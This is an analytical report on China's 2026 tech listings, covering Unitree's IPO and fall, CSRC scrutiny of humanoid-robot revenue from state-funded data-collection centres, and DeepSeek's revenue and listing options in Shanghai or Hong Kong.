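Unitree, a Hangzhou maker of robot dogs and humanoids, sold its shares at 150.80 yuan each and raised 6.1 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). The shares opened on the STAR Market on 19 August 2026 at 1,100 yuan, 629 percent above the offer price, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Reuters describes the debut as a more than fivefold rise, probably because the shares ended the day well below their opening price.

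At 1,100 yuan a share, Unitree was worth 444.9 billion yuan, about 260 times its 2025 revenue. The shares dipped below 500 yuan on 10 September, according to Gasgoo's *Robot "IPO Wave" Hits the Brakes* (2026), and on 21 September Reuters reported that they were down 55 percent from their peak. Investors who had bought in the IPO still had about three times their money, but people who bought at the high prices of the first days had lost money.

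The fall was probably awkward for the regulators, who had handled the application unusually fast. The listing committee approved it 73 days after the exchange accepted it, which China Daily calls a record.

The Information's *China Curbs Humanoid IPOs After Unitree’s Volatile Debut* reported on 9 September that the CSRC had informally told some investment banks and investment firms it was tightening its standards for listings by humanoid robot companies. The regulator wanted to cool a sector with many copycats and few real technical advances. According to Gasgoo's summary, applicants would have a better chance if they could show recurring revenue, shrinking losses or genuine innovation. The CSRC had not published any such rule.

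Reuters then cited its own sources in a report carried by The Straits Times. One said humanoid IPOs were effectively frozen for now. Another said there was no formal ban and called the move a slowdown limited to the sector. The CSRC did not respond. The difference matters most to a company with good accounts, which could still list during a slowdown but not a freeze.

The exchange continued to review at least one robot company. Deep Robotics, another Hangzhou robot maker, moved to the "inquired" stage in the week to 4 October, according to 王 (2026), *云深处、博睿康等企业回复问询 47家公司因财报更新审核状态变为“中止”*. But it mostly makes robot dogs and sold only four humanoids in 2024 and 2025 combined, so the guidance may not have covered it, and its progress doesn't rule out a freeze on humanoid makers.

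The exchange was asking about revenue before the guidance came out. DoNews reported that by 17 August, two days before Unitree's debut, Deep Robotics had published its answers to 15 questions from the exchange, including one about whether its revenue would last. Unitree's fall seems to have made regulators stricter about a problem they already knew about.

Unitree is not the best example of that problem. It made a profit in 2025 and earned 43.65 percent of its main-business revenue abroad. In the first nine months of that year, research and education brought in 73.6 percent of its humanoid revenue, and industrial uses only about 9 percent. Many Chinese universities are state-funded, so some of these sales were to state-backed customers. But a university buying a few robots for its laboratories is very different from a local government funding a new company to buy hundreds.

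### How a data-collection centre turns public money into sales

Humanoid robots need recordings of physical movements, which are scarce, whereas language models can learn from existing text. In a data-collection centre, people guide robots through tasks such as folding shirts or sorting crates while equipment records each attempt. The robot maker AgiBot runs a centre in Shanghai that sells its recordings for up to several hundred yuan an hour, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hype or real cash flow*.

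By July 2026 China had 27 data-collection sites, according to the Hangzhou government's *Unitree IPO a boost to robotics sector* (2026). A source close to humanoid-robot investors told Reuters that local governments could provide 80 to 90 percent of the initial investment in such sites and in joint ventures with robot makers.

In a hypothetical example, a city and a robot maker set up a centre with 100 million yuan, of which the city pays 85 million and the maker 15 million. The centre spends 80 million on the maker's robots and keeps the rest for rent and wages. The maker delivers the robots and records 80 million yuan in sales. Its other customers bring in 240 million, and investors value the company at 20 times its annual sales.

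| | Without the centre | With the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | 240 million yuan | 320 million yuan |
| Valuation at 20 times sales | 4.8 billion yuan | 6.4 billion yuan |
| Meets a 300 million yuan revenue threshold | No | Yes |

The maker has invested 15 million yuan and gained 1.6 billion in valuation. Its revenue has also passed the minimum in two of the STAR Market's financial standards.

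None of this requires fraud, since the robots exist and the centre has paid for them. But the size of the city's stake affects the accounts. If the maker controlled the centre, it would have to combine the centre's accounts with its own and remove the sale from its revenue, because a company cannot earn revenue from itself. With a 15 percent stake, it can normally count most or all of the sale.

In the second year, the centre already has its robots, so the maker's sales fall back to 240 million yuan unless the centre needs more robots or another city builds a centre. To keep growing this way, the maker needs more new centres every year.

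A centre could pay for more robots by selling data. At 300 yuan an hour, it would have to sell about 267,000 hours to recover the 80 million yuan it spent on robots, not counting wages. The whole sector has only about 500,000 hours of high-quality training data, according to industry estimates in SigmaLive's *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation. A centre can sell the same recording more than once, but it would still need many buyers.

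In April 2026, Reuters visited a centre in Liuzhou, in southern China's Guangxi region, that collects data on robot movements. The robot maker UBTech had won an $18 million tender from the regional government to supply the centre with humanoids and related equipment. The centre had more than 100 robots and planned to sell its data to factories. A novice operator might need 300 attempts to record one usable movement, while an experienced operator might need 50. Three employees said the project depended on subsidies and had no clear path to a profit.

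Direct state purchases are growing quickly too. Reuters reviewed nearly 1,000 completed public tenders and found that Chinese governments at all levels spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. These orders are harder for investors to exclude from a company's results than subsidies are. Deep Robotics disclosed that subsidies made up about 42 percent of its 2025 net profit, so investors can subtract them. An order from a government-funded centre is counted with ordinary sales, and investors may not recognise it unless the company describes the customer.

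### Whether some valuations would fall by 60 to 70 percent

The source close to investors also estimated that some robot companies would lose 60 to 70 percent of their valuation without the revenue linked to data-collection centres. If investors kept valuing these companies at the same multiple of sales, a fall that large would mean the centres provide 60 to 70 percent of their revenue. In the invented example, the centres provide 25 percent of the maker's revenue, so it would lose a quarter of its value without them.

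Investors would probably lower the multiple as well, since they pay a high one because they expect fast growth. If the same maker lost half of its 320 million yuan in sales and investors then valued it at 14 times sales instead of 20, its valuation would drop 65 percent, from 6.4 billion yuan to 2.24 billion. The estimate could therefore be right for a company that gets only about half its revenue from centres.

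Even that is far above the average. Data production accounted for 22 percent of global humanoid robot revenue in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. If Unitree sold no humanoids for this purpose, the average for all other makers would be about 30 percent. A few companies may depend on centres as heavily as the source believes, but the industry as a whole does not.

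UBTech's orders show how large state demand can become for a single company. In the last quarter of 2025, UBTech won contracts worth at least $123 million from state-owned enterprises, slightly more than its humanoid revenue for the whole year. Its 2025 deals included data-collection centres in Guangxi and Sichuan, according to Caixin Global's *Unitree defends robot sales as rival claims market crown* (2026). The company is already listed in Hong Kong, so it doesn't need to pass an IPO review.

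The estimate comes from one unnamed person, who did not identify the companies. Some private valuations had already fallen by September, but less sharply. The venture capitalist Leo Wang told Reuters about cuts of 30 to 50 percent.

### An accusation from inside the industry

On 10 September, Shao Tianlan publicly accused many robot companies of using data-collection centres and deals with local governments, investors and suppliers to create false and unsustainable income. Shao is the founder and chief executive of Mech-Mind, which makes vision and guidance systems for industrial robots. In a WeChat post, he called the practice "illegal, unethical, and unwise", according to Yicai Global's *Mech-Mind’s Founder Calls Out Galbot in Comments Under His Post* (2026). He added that these companies claimed to have government support, although no official had publicly confirmed it.

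In a comment under the post, he named Galbot, a start-up valued at more than 20 billion yuan, but gave no details. Galbot responded that it did not engage in "meaningless verbal battles" and would concentrate on its products, but did not address the accusation about its revenue. Galbot does have some customers outside data collection, including pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities that use its robots to pick medicines from shelves.

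Shao knows the industry, but he competes in it for investors' money. Mech-Mind had listed in Hong Kong nine days earlier. It earned 50.3 percent of its revenue overseas, according to TechNode's *Mech-Mind clears Hong Kong listing hearing as overseas revenue passes 50%* (2026). Stricter treatment of Chinese state orders would therefore make it look better than many rivals. No regulator has publicly endorsed his claims. Calling income "false" is a much more serious charge than calling it "unsustainable". The Liuzhou centre supports the weaker charge, since its robots are real but its business may not last.

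Supporters of state orders reply that China has built industries this way before. Governments paid for early production of electric vehicles and solar panels, prices fell, and a few companies became competitive worldwide. Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Reuters that waste is "part of the discovery mechanism" in this approach. The investor Robert Wu argued that robot models need data, and that collecting it requires many robots that are not yet commercially useful.

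The comparison has limits. Cars and solar panels were mature products when China expanded production, while Liuzhou's humanoids do simple tasks at only a fifth of a person's speed or output. Lee herself warned that overcapacity is hard to reverse. The government may get its industry even if only five of 150 robot makers survive, but people who bought shares in the others will have lost their money.

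Private demand isn't necessarily steadier than state demand. Entertainment and performance brought in 26 percent of humanoid revenue in 2025, more than data production. Since then, the daily rent for a dancing robot in China has fallen from about $1,500 to between $440 and $600, according to the rental platform Sharebot. Some state customers have a practical reason to buy. The power company State Grid plans to spend $1 billion on robots for inspection and maintenance, and state media reported that each robot would save at least $74,000 a year in labour costs. If the savings are real, State Grid could keep buying robots even if no policy required it to.

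It is more useful to ask whether a buyer uses the product and would pay for it again with its own money than to look only at who owns the buyer.

### What the Shanghai exchange asks about customers

The exchange already asks companies such questions in writing. On 29 October it wrote to Risong, a listed maker of automated production lines that wanted to sell new shares to selected investors. One customer that had entered Risong's top five only in 2025 accounted for 31 percent of sales in the first half of 2026. According to Risong's published reply, the exchange asked why business with new customers had grown so large and whether the final users were using the equipment. It also asked about any hidden ties between Risong, its suppliers and its customers, and about payments from third parties.

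These questions would expose many of the weaknesses of a data-collection centre. The question about actual use would show whether a centre had bought robots and left them in storage, and the one about payments could show whether the robot maker had lent it the money. Risong's bank and accountants also had to check the answers, which put their own reputations at risk.

The exchange has also put such questions to Intellifusion (云天励飞), a Shenzhen AI company listed on the STAR Market that sells AI chips, computing services and consumer devices. Its 2025 revenue rose 46 percent to 1.34 billion yuan. After reading its annual report, the exchange asked it to list the five largest customers of several business lines, disclose any ties to them and how much they still owed, and explain whether the growth could last. Intellifusion's reply, *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), shows that the exchange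 asked for public-sector customers separately.

One of Intellifusion's answers shows how complicated a company's ties to its customers can be. Its largest customer for chips and modules bought 14 million yuan's worth in 2025, owed 19 million at the end of the year, and had paid none of that by 31 May 2026. The customer is not legally a related party, but Intellifusion owns 1.93 percent of a company whose subsidiary owns 66 percent of the customer. Intellifusion disclosed this link, though such a small indirect stake is not evidence of a sham sale.

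Intellifusion is not mainly a developer of language models, and its letter concerned an annual report, not an IPO. The Shanghai exchange has not publicly questioned a large model developer in a comparable way. MiniMax and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong, so they didn't have to answer the Shanghai exchange's questions.

The September guidance on revenue covered only humanoid makers. The slowdown extended to AI and chip companies in November, reportedly because of the falling market, not doubts about their customers. In a broader official statement on 27 November, regulators promised to keep out any technology company that inflated its results. If DeepSeek applies, the exchange will almost certainly ask it about its largest customers, as it asked Risong and Intellifusion.

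### DeepSeek's revenue and who pays it

DeepSeek's reported revenue of 475 million yuan for January to July was roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. That implies 2025 revenue of about 48 million yuan. If that is right, DeepSeek cannot use the STAR Market's fourth financial standard until it has audited results for 2026.

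Liang reported $1 billion in annualised revenue in September, more than double the level of a few months before, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. That is about 560 million yuan a month, more than DeepSeek earned in the first seven months of the year combined.

Both figures come from unnamed people. Liang was asking investors for money when he gave them the $1 billion figure, and it isn't clear which period DeepSeek used to calculate it.

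Almost all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from developers and companies that pay to send requests to its models, according to 张's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*, a summary of The Information's September report. Its chatbot is free and has no advertising. In the first seven months, sales of model access had a gross margin of 82.9 percent, so running the models cost about 17 yuan for every 100 yuan of sales. DeepSeek still made a loss after research and other costs that gross margin excludes.

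This kind of revenue should be easier to verify than robot sales. A centre can buy 100 robots and barely use them, but DeepSeek's customers normally pay for the amount of text its models process, so its records should show who used the models, when and how much. A state-backed customer could still inflate sales by sending pointless requests, but it would have to pay for them every month, whereas one large order is enough to inflate a robot maker's sales.

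Usage fees are less certain to last. Customers can quickly switch to another developer's model, or pay a cloud company to run DeepSeek's own open models. DeepSeek also raised its prices by 2.3 to 4.5 times in August, though Liang told investors that customers had not left.

The revenue figures leave some doubt about whether paid use has grown. If annualised revenue was between $400 million and $500 million before the increase, a 2.3-fold price rise alone would have lifted it to between $920 million and $1.15 billion. Revenue of $1 billion therefore means that paid use had hardly grown, and it may have fallen if the average price increase was larger. Perhaps customers moved to a cheaper DeepSeek model, or some older prices still applied when Liang gave the figure. The exchange would have good reason to ask for monthly usage as well as revenue.

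If revenue continued at September's rate for the rest of 2026, the last four months would bring in about 2.2 billion yuan, nearly five times the total for January to July. Most of the year's revenue would come from only a few months at the new prices, and an applicant could hardly use that alone to prove its customers were loyal. Accounts for the first half of 2027 would be much better evidence.

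None of these reports gives the share of revenue from government bodies or state-owned companies. Public bodies that use DeepSeek may pay it nothing, because a city government can run the free weights on its own servers. Official enthusiasm could therefore spread DeepSeek's models widely without adding to its sales, while a robot maker gets paid for every robot a government buys.

This lowers the risk that state orders have inflated DeepSeek's revenue. But if DeepSeek applied under the fifth standard, which looks at how widely people use a company's models, the exchange might ask how much of that use came from public bodies that had adopted a free model because of official policy.

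Liang told investors that increasing revenue was not a priority, and DeepSeek uses more than 70 percent of its computing power to train new models. It therefore has little reason to arrange artificial sales. A listing could give it one, because public shareholders would compare its revenue with its competitors' every few months. Z.ai has announced annualised revenue of $1.8 billion, and MiniMax reported a rise from $150 million in February to $800 million in August.

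### Shareholders that may also be customers

China Mobile and China Telecom, two state-controlled telephone companies, bought shares in DeepSeek's second round. China Mobile's 8 billion yuan investment does not count as revenue for DeepSeek. If China Mobile also paid to use DeepSeek's models, those payments would be revenue from a state-backed customer. The national AI fund owns shares too, but it has no obvious reason to buy model access.

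No published report shows that either telephone company pays DeepSeek. Both sell cloud services and could offer its models to their customers, but they could do this using DeepSeek's free model weights. China Mobile has bought from young technology companies before. In July 2025, AgiBot and Unitree jointly won a 120 million yuan order from it for humanoid robots and related equipment, according to Caixin Global's *Robot maker Unitree steps closer to China IPO* (2025).

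A shareholder that is also a customer can gain from its own purchases. If China Mobile spent an extra 100 million yuan a year on DeepSeek's models, and investors kept valuing DeepSeek at about 90 times its annualised revenue, DeepSeek's valuation would rise by about 9 billion yuan. China Mobile's 1.32 percent stake would gain about 119 million yuan, more than the extra spending for a year.

At a valuation of 90 times revenue, any shareholder with more than about 1.1 percent could add more to the value of its stake than it spends as a customer. Tencent and CATL, both private companies, own enough to do this, while China Telecom's stake of roughly 0.5 percent is too small. The gain would be on paper, and the lock-up would prevent a quick sale. Nothing indicates that any shareholder has tried this, but the incentive grows with the valuation and has little to do with whether the state owns the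 customer.

Chinese listing rules normally treat a shareholder as a related party only if it owns at least 5 percent. China Mobile owns well below that, so its purchases would not automatically count as related-party transactions. The exchange could still ask about them, because it can look at the substance of a relationship. It would also ask about payments from DeepSeek to China Mobile. If DeepSeek rented servers from China Mobile while China Mobile bought access to its models, each could report sales to the other even if the payments largely cancelled out.

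DeepSeek could answer most of these questions fairly easily. It publishes its prices, so a prospectus could show whether a shareholder paid the same as other customers. Its usage records could show whether the shareholder had used what it paid for.

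## Listing in Hong Kong and the risk of political inquiries

A Hong Kong listing would open DeepSeek to more foreign investors, but the CSRC would still have to clear it, as it does for any mainland company listing there. Two other Chinese AI companies reportedly suspended their plans to list in Hong Kong in late November 2026, after the authorities began investigating Shanghai's Communist Party chief. No published evidence connects DeepSeek to him, but the investigation could slow approvals even for unconnected companies.

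### How a mainland company lists in Hong Kong

A mainland company can list in Hong Kong by selling H shares, which are shares in the company itself. Alternatively, its owners can set up a holding company abroad, typically in the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands, and list that instead. ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* describes the second method as an indirect listing. Bankers call companies with this structure red chips. Many start-ups chose it because they could more easily take dollars from foreign venture capital funds.

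In both cases the Hong Kong exchange reviews the application, and the company must also file with the CSRC within three working days of applying, under rules that took effect in March 2023. The CSRC then has 20 working days to clear the filing, but time spent waiting for more documents or consulting other ministries doesn't count. The CSRC can therefore delay a Hong Kong listing without refusing it, much as it can on the mainland.

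The rules forbid listings that the authorities think would endanger national security and listings by companies under investigation for a crime or a serious violation. Companies that skip the filing risk a penalty. In April 2026, the CSRC imposed its first penalty for breaching the rules, as Zhou (2026) reported in *CSRC reaffirms US listing access, issues first penalty for offshore filing*.

DeepSeek could probably meet Hong Kong's financial requirements. One of the exchange's tests requires a market value of at least HK$4 billion and revenue of at least HK$500 million in the latest financial year, but does not require a profit. DeepSeek's reported revenue for January to July 2026 was about $70 million, or roughly HK$550 million, so its full-year revenue should qualify.

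Some shareholders could also sell sooner. Chinese company law would still bar existing shareholders from selling for a year after the listing, but the STAR Market's three-year lock-up for a controlling shareholder would not apply. The main limit would then be the lock-ups in the investors' contracts with DeepSeek.

### The restrictions on offshore companies

In March 2026 the CSRC confirmed that it had told some red-chip companies to unwind their offshore structures before listing. This could delay some IPOs by at least six months, according to Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026) described the policy as discouragement rather than an outright ban.

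Sources told Khaleej Times that regulators wanted more control over how red-chip companies used the money they raised. Advisers quoted by ION Analytics suggested that regulators also wanted to limit the flow of capital out of China and discourage American funds from investing in strategically important industries. This last aim could count against any Hong Kong listing by DeepSeek, whatever its structure.

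When a company unwinds an offshore structure, its investors have to exchange their shares in the foreign holding company for shares in the mainland business, or sell them. The company may have to buy out those who sell, and the restructuring can create tax bills.

The offshore route was already shrinking before March. Chambers' *Private Equity 2025* (2025) reports that the CSRC had cleared 195 companies to list abroad, 121 in Hong Kong and 74 elsewhere. Of the 195 listings, 121 were indirect, so at least 47 of those in Hong Kong (39 percent) must have been indirect, even if all 74 elsewhere were. In 2025, only about a fifth of the 131 Hong Kong listings that China approved involved offshore holdings, according to figures from the law firm Han Kun in The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*.

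None of this should affect DeepSeek directly. It is registered in Hangzhou, and nearly all its second-round investors hold their shares through a partnership there. It could sell H shares without first moving the company back to China.

### Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot

Z.ai started trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 after raising about $560 million. MiniMax followed a day later, having raised about $620 million. Z.ai's shares rose 13 percent on their first day, while MiniMax's doubled. By September Z.ai was worth $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). That was about ten times its value at the offer price.

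These listings show that the CSRC has allowed developers of large language models to sell shares to foreign investors. Z.ai is the closer precedent for DeepSeek because it sold H shares. MiniMax listed through a Cayman company two months before the CSRC confirmed its new guidance.

Z.ai's valuation is less encouraging for DeepSeek than the rise in its share price suggests. At $66 billion, Z.ai was worth about 37 times its announced annualised revenue of $1.8 billion. At the same multiple, DeepSeek's reported revenue of $1 billion would make it worth $37 billion, well under half the valuation investors agreed for the second round. To match that valuation in Hong Kong, DeepSeek would have to persuade investors that it would grow much faster than Z.ai.

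Moonshot's application shows how the new restrictions work. In April the company had not decided whether to dismantle its Cayman structure. By August it was reorganising and bringing in state-backed investors, hoping to win approval, according to a Financial Times report cited in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026). It filed confidentially in Hong Kong in early September, Osawa wrote in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*.

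China Money Network reports that Moonshot wants to raise $3 billion, while 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) puts the figure at up to $5 billion. Moonshot's private valuation rose from $4.3 billion in December 2025 to $50 billion in the round under way in September, so the target may have changed too.

Days after the filing, Moonshot was reportedly also considering a listing in Shanghai. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributed this to the company's need for cash and the long queue in Hong Kong, where more than 530 companies had applications pending in March. In August, people close to the plan expected trading to start between the end of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. There have been no reports since then that the CSRC has cleared the listing.

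### Why StepFun and Infinigence stopped

On 24 November, Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) announced that the Communist Party's disciplinary commission and the state supervisory commission were investigating Chen for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws". Lin's *Shanghai Party Chief Chen Jining Under Investigation* (2026) reports that he had also been mayor of Beijing, environment minister and president of Tsinghua University. The authorities have not said what he is suspected of doing. The China analyst Bishop wrote in *Another Politburo member goes down* (2026), published the same day as the announcement, that the cause was unknown.

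Reuters reported on 4 December that StepFun, which develops AI models in Shanghai, and Infinigence, which supplies AI developers with computing power, had suspended their Hong Kong plans shortly after the announcement. Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans*. Two people also said the CSRC was reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, including those of the Shanghai Future Industries Fund, which has about $2.2 billion.

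Reuters said it had not established wrongdoing by any of the companies it named. Neither company replied to its questions, nor did the CSRC or the disciplinary commission. It is unclear whether the companies decided to stop on their own or a regulator told them to.

StepFun had done a lot to prepare. In January it raised more than 5 billion yuan from investors including several Shanghai state funds, TechNode reported. Two sources told Reuters that StepFun gave up its Cayman structure because a mainland one suited a company with so much state capital. The Standard's *Stepfun Chinas AI Six Tigers finishes new US25b funding round* reports that StepFun became a joint-stock company in late April and mentions market rumours that it wanted to raise about $500 million in Hong Kong.

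The suspension probably won't leave StepFun short of money soon. In May it was about to complete a private round of nearly $2.5 billion, according to Yicai's *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion*. That is five times the rumoured size of the IPO. Bloomberg reported in October that Infinigence had filed confidentially and was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, but Reuters could not verify this.

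Analysts told Reuters that state money and ties to powerful officials can help determine which Chinese AI companies attract investment and go public. A city leader may make AI a priority, introduce founders to investors and encourage local state funds to back a company. Private investors then have more confidence in it, partly because they expect officials to help it get permits, customers and eventually a listing. Chen promoted start-ups founded by Tsinghua graduates so actively that local investors called him "the headmaster". One person said nearly every AI company in Shanghai sought his support.

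When such an official comes under investigation, investigators may want to know why a state fund chose a company, what it paid and who benefited. A regulator has little reason to clear an IPO before it knows the answers, since it would share the blame if something was wrong. The investment bank also has reason to wait, because it has to vouch for the company's ownership. An IPO can therefore be delayed for months even if nobody has accused the company of wrongdoing.

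The timing fits this explanation, but the companies may also have had other reasons. Technology shares had already fallen sharply, and the CSRC was slowing mainland listings. StepFun had reportedly planned to file in Hong Kong by the end of June, when more than 500 companies were waiting to list there.

### How far the inquiry reaches DeepSeek

DeepSeek shares some investors with these companies. The table compares the backers named in press reports and company records. A dash means no link has been reported.

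| Backer | StepFun | Infinigence | Moonshot | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funds linked to China Life | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| China Mobile | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| IDG Capital | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment | Yes | Yes | – | – |

Tencent's investment in a company is a poor guide to political risk because Tencent has invested in so many AI companies. It owns more than 20 percent of Enflame, a Shanghai chip designer, and is its largest customer. The CSRC still approved Enflame's STAR Market registration on 9 July, Caixin reported. The approval came more than four months before the announcement about Chen, so it shows only that Tencent's involvement was no obstacle then.

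According to government records, Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, a city investment company, supported both StepFun and Infinigence. This distinguishes them from DeepSeek, whose named shareholders do not include the company. DeepSeek's largest state investors are national companies, such as China Mobile, and the fund that invested directly in June is also national.

The closest known connection is IDG Capital, which bought DeepSeek shares in both rounds. The Shanghai Future Industries Fund, whose investments the CSRC is reportedly reviewing, has chosen IDG as one of the firms that manage money for it, according to 科创板日报. By the end of April the fund had committed 4.535 billion yuan to 38 smaller funds, an average of about 119 million each. IDG invested roughly 6.5 billion yuan in DeepSeek. There is no evidence that any of this came from the Shanghai fund, and an average commitment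 from the fund, even if invested entirely in DeepSeek, would make up less than 2 percent of it.

Other indirect links may exist, because the 31 partners in DeepSeek's second round brought in many investors of their own. No published record shows that DeepSeek received money from a fund under review or that Chen helped with its funding or listing. Either would link the inquiry directly to DeepSeek. Chen's known posts were in Beijing and Shanghai, not Zhejiang, and Liang is not a Tsinghua graduate.

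DeepSeek wants to list in Shanghai, but the city's party chief doesn't decide which companies the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepts. The CSRC runs the exchange, and DeepSeek's tutoring filing would go to the CSRC's office in Zhejiang.

A general slowdown is a more realistic risk. Analysts told Reuters that the inquiry would probably worsen the existing delay in technology approvals. Officials checking old investments have less time for new applications, and may want more evidence about any company with state shareholders. State investors supplied about 27 percent of DeepSeek's second round, so the CSRC could ask how each one decided to invest.

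Two people told Reuters that not all Shanghai technology companies were affected and that some investment delays would ease once Chen had a successor. The last investigation of a serving Shanghai party chief began in September 2006, and Xi Jinping became his permanent replacement in March 2007. A similar interval this time would end in late May 2027, about a month after the earliest date DeepSeek could realistically apply. But the party will also choose a new national leadership in 2027, and officials may avoid controversial decisions until it has done so.

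### When Hong Kong could become the fallback

No report gives DeepSeek's reasons for preferring the STAR Market, but the choice is typical of national champions. Mainland shares often fetch higher valuations in some technology sectors, according to Conventus Law. That would help DeepSeek, which is already valued at far more per yuan of revenue than Z.ai. A mainland listing would also keep most of DeepSeek's shares in Chinese hands.

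Hong Kong can handle a large offering. Zhongji Innolight, a mainland-listed maker of optical parts for data centres, planned to raise $8 billion there in July, Gordon reported. Selling a tenth of DeepSeek's shares at its latest valuation would raise about $10 billion, more than a quarter of the $37 billion that all Hong Kong IPOs raised in 2025.

The CSRC might even come to prefer a Hong Kong listing, because a share sale there would take less money out of the mainland market. It would still take some, since mainland investors can buy many Hong Kong shares through a trading link called Stock Connect.

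For Hong Kong to become a serious alternative, the CSRC would have to keep large mainland offerings waiting well into 2027 while clearing AI companies to list in Hong Kong. It would also have to accept foreign shareholders in DeepSeek, which has become more of a national symbol than Z.ai or MiniMax was in January. Moonshot will be the best test. DeepSeek will have a good reason to reconsider if Moonshot gets clearance while Yangtze Memory is still waiting in Shanghai, but would gain little from moving to Hong Kong if Moonshot is stuck as well.

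DeepSeek would also have to want a listing enough to change its plans, most likely for its employees' sake. Much of the preparation would carry over, since it needs audited accounts and must convert to a joint-stock company whether it lists on the mainland or in Hong Kong.

DeepSeek could list in Hong Kong first and in Shanghai once the market there recovers. This may become easier. In August the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, promised to support Hong Kong-listed companies that want to sell shares on the mainland, according to Caixin Global's *China Backs Hong Kong Firms for Mainland Listings* (2026). Luxshare, an Apple supplier already listed on the mainland, took the opposite route in July, raising $3.1 billion in Hong Kong.

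The public might not notice such a change at first, because Hong Kong lets technology companies apply confidentially and the CSRC's rules let them ask for their filings to be published later.
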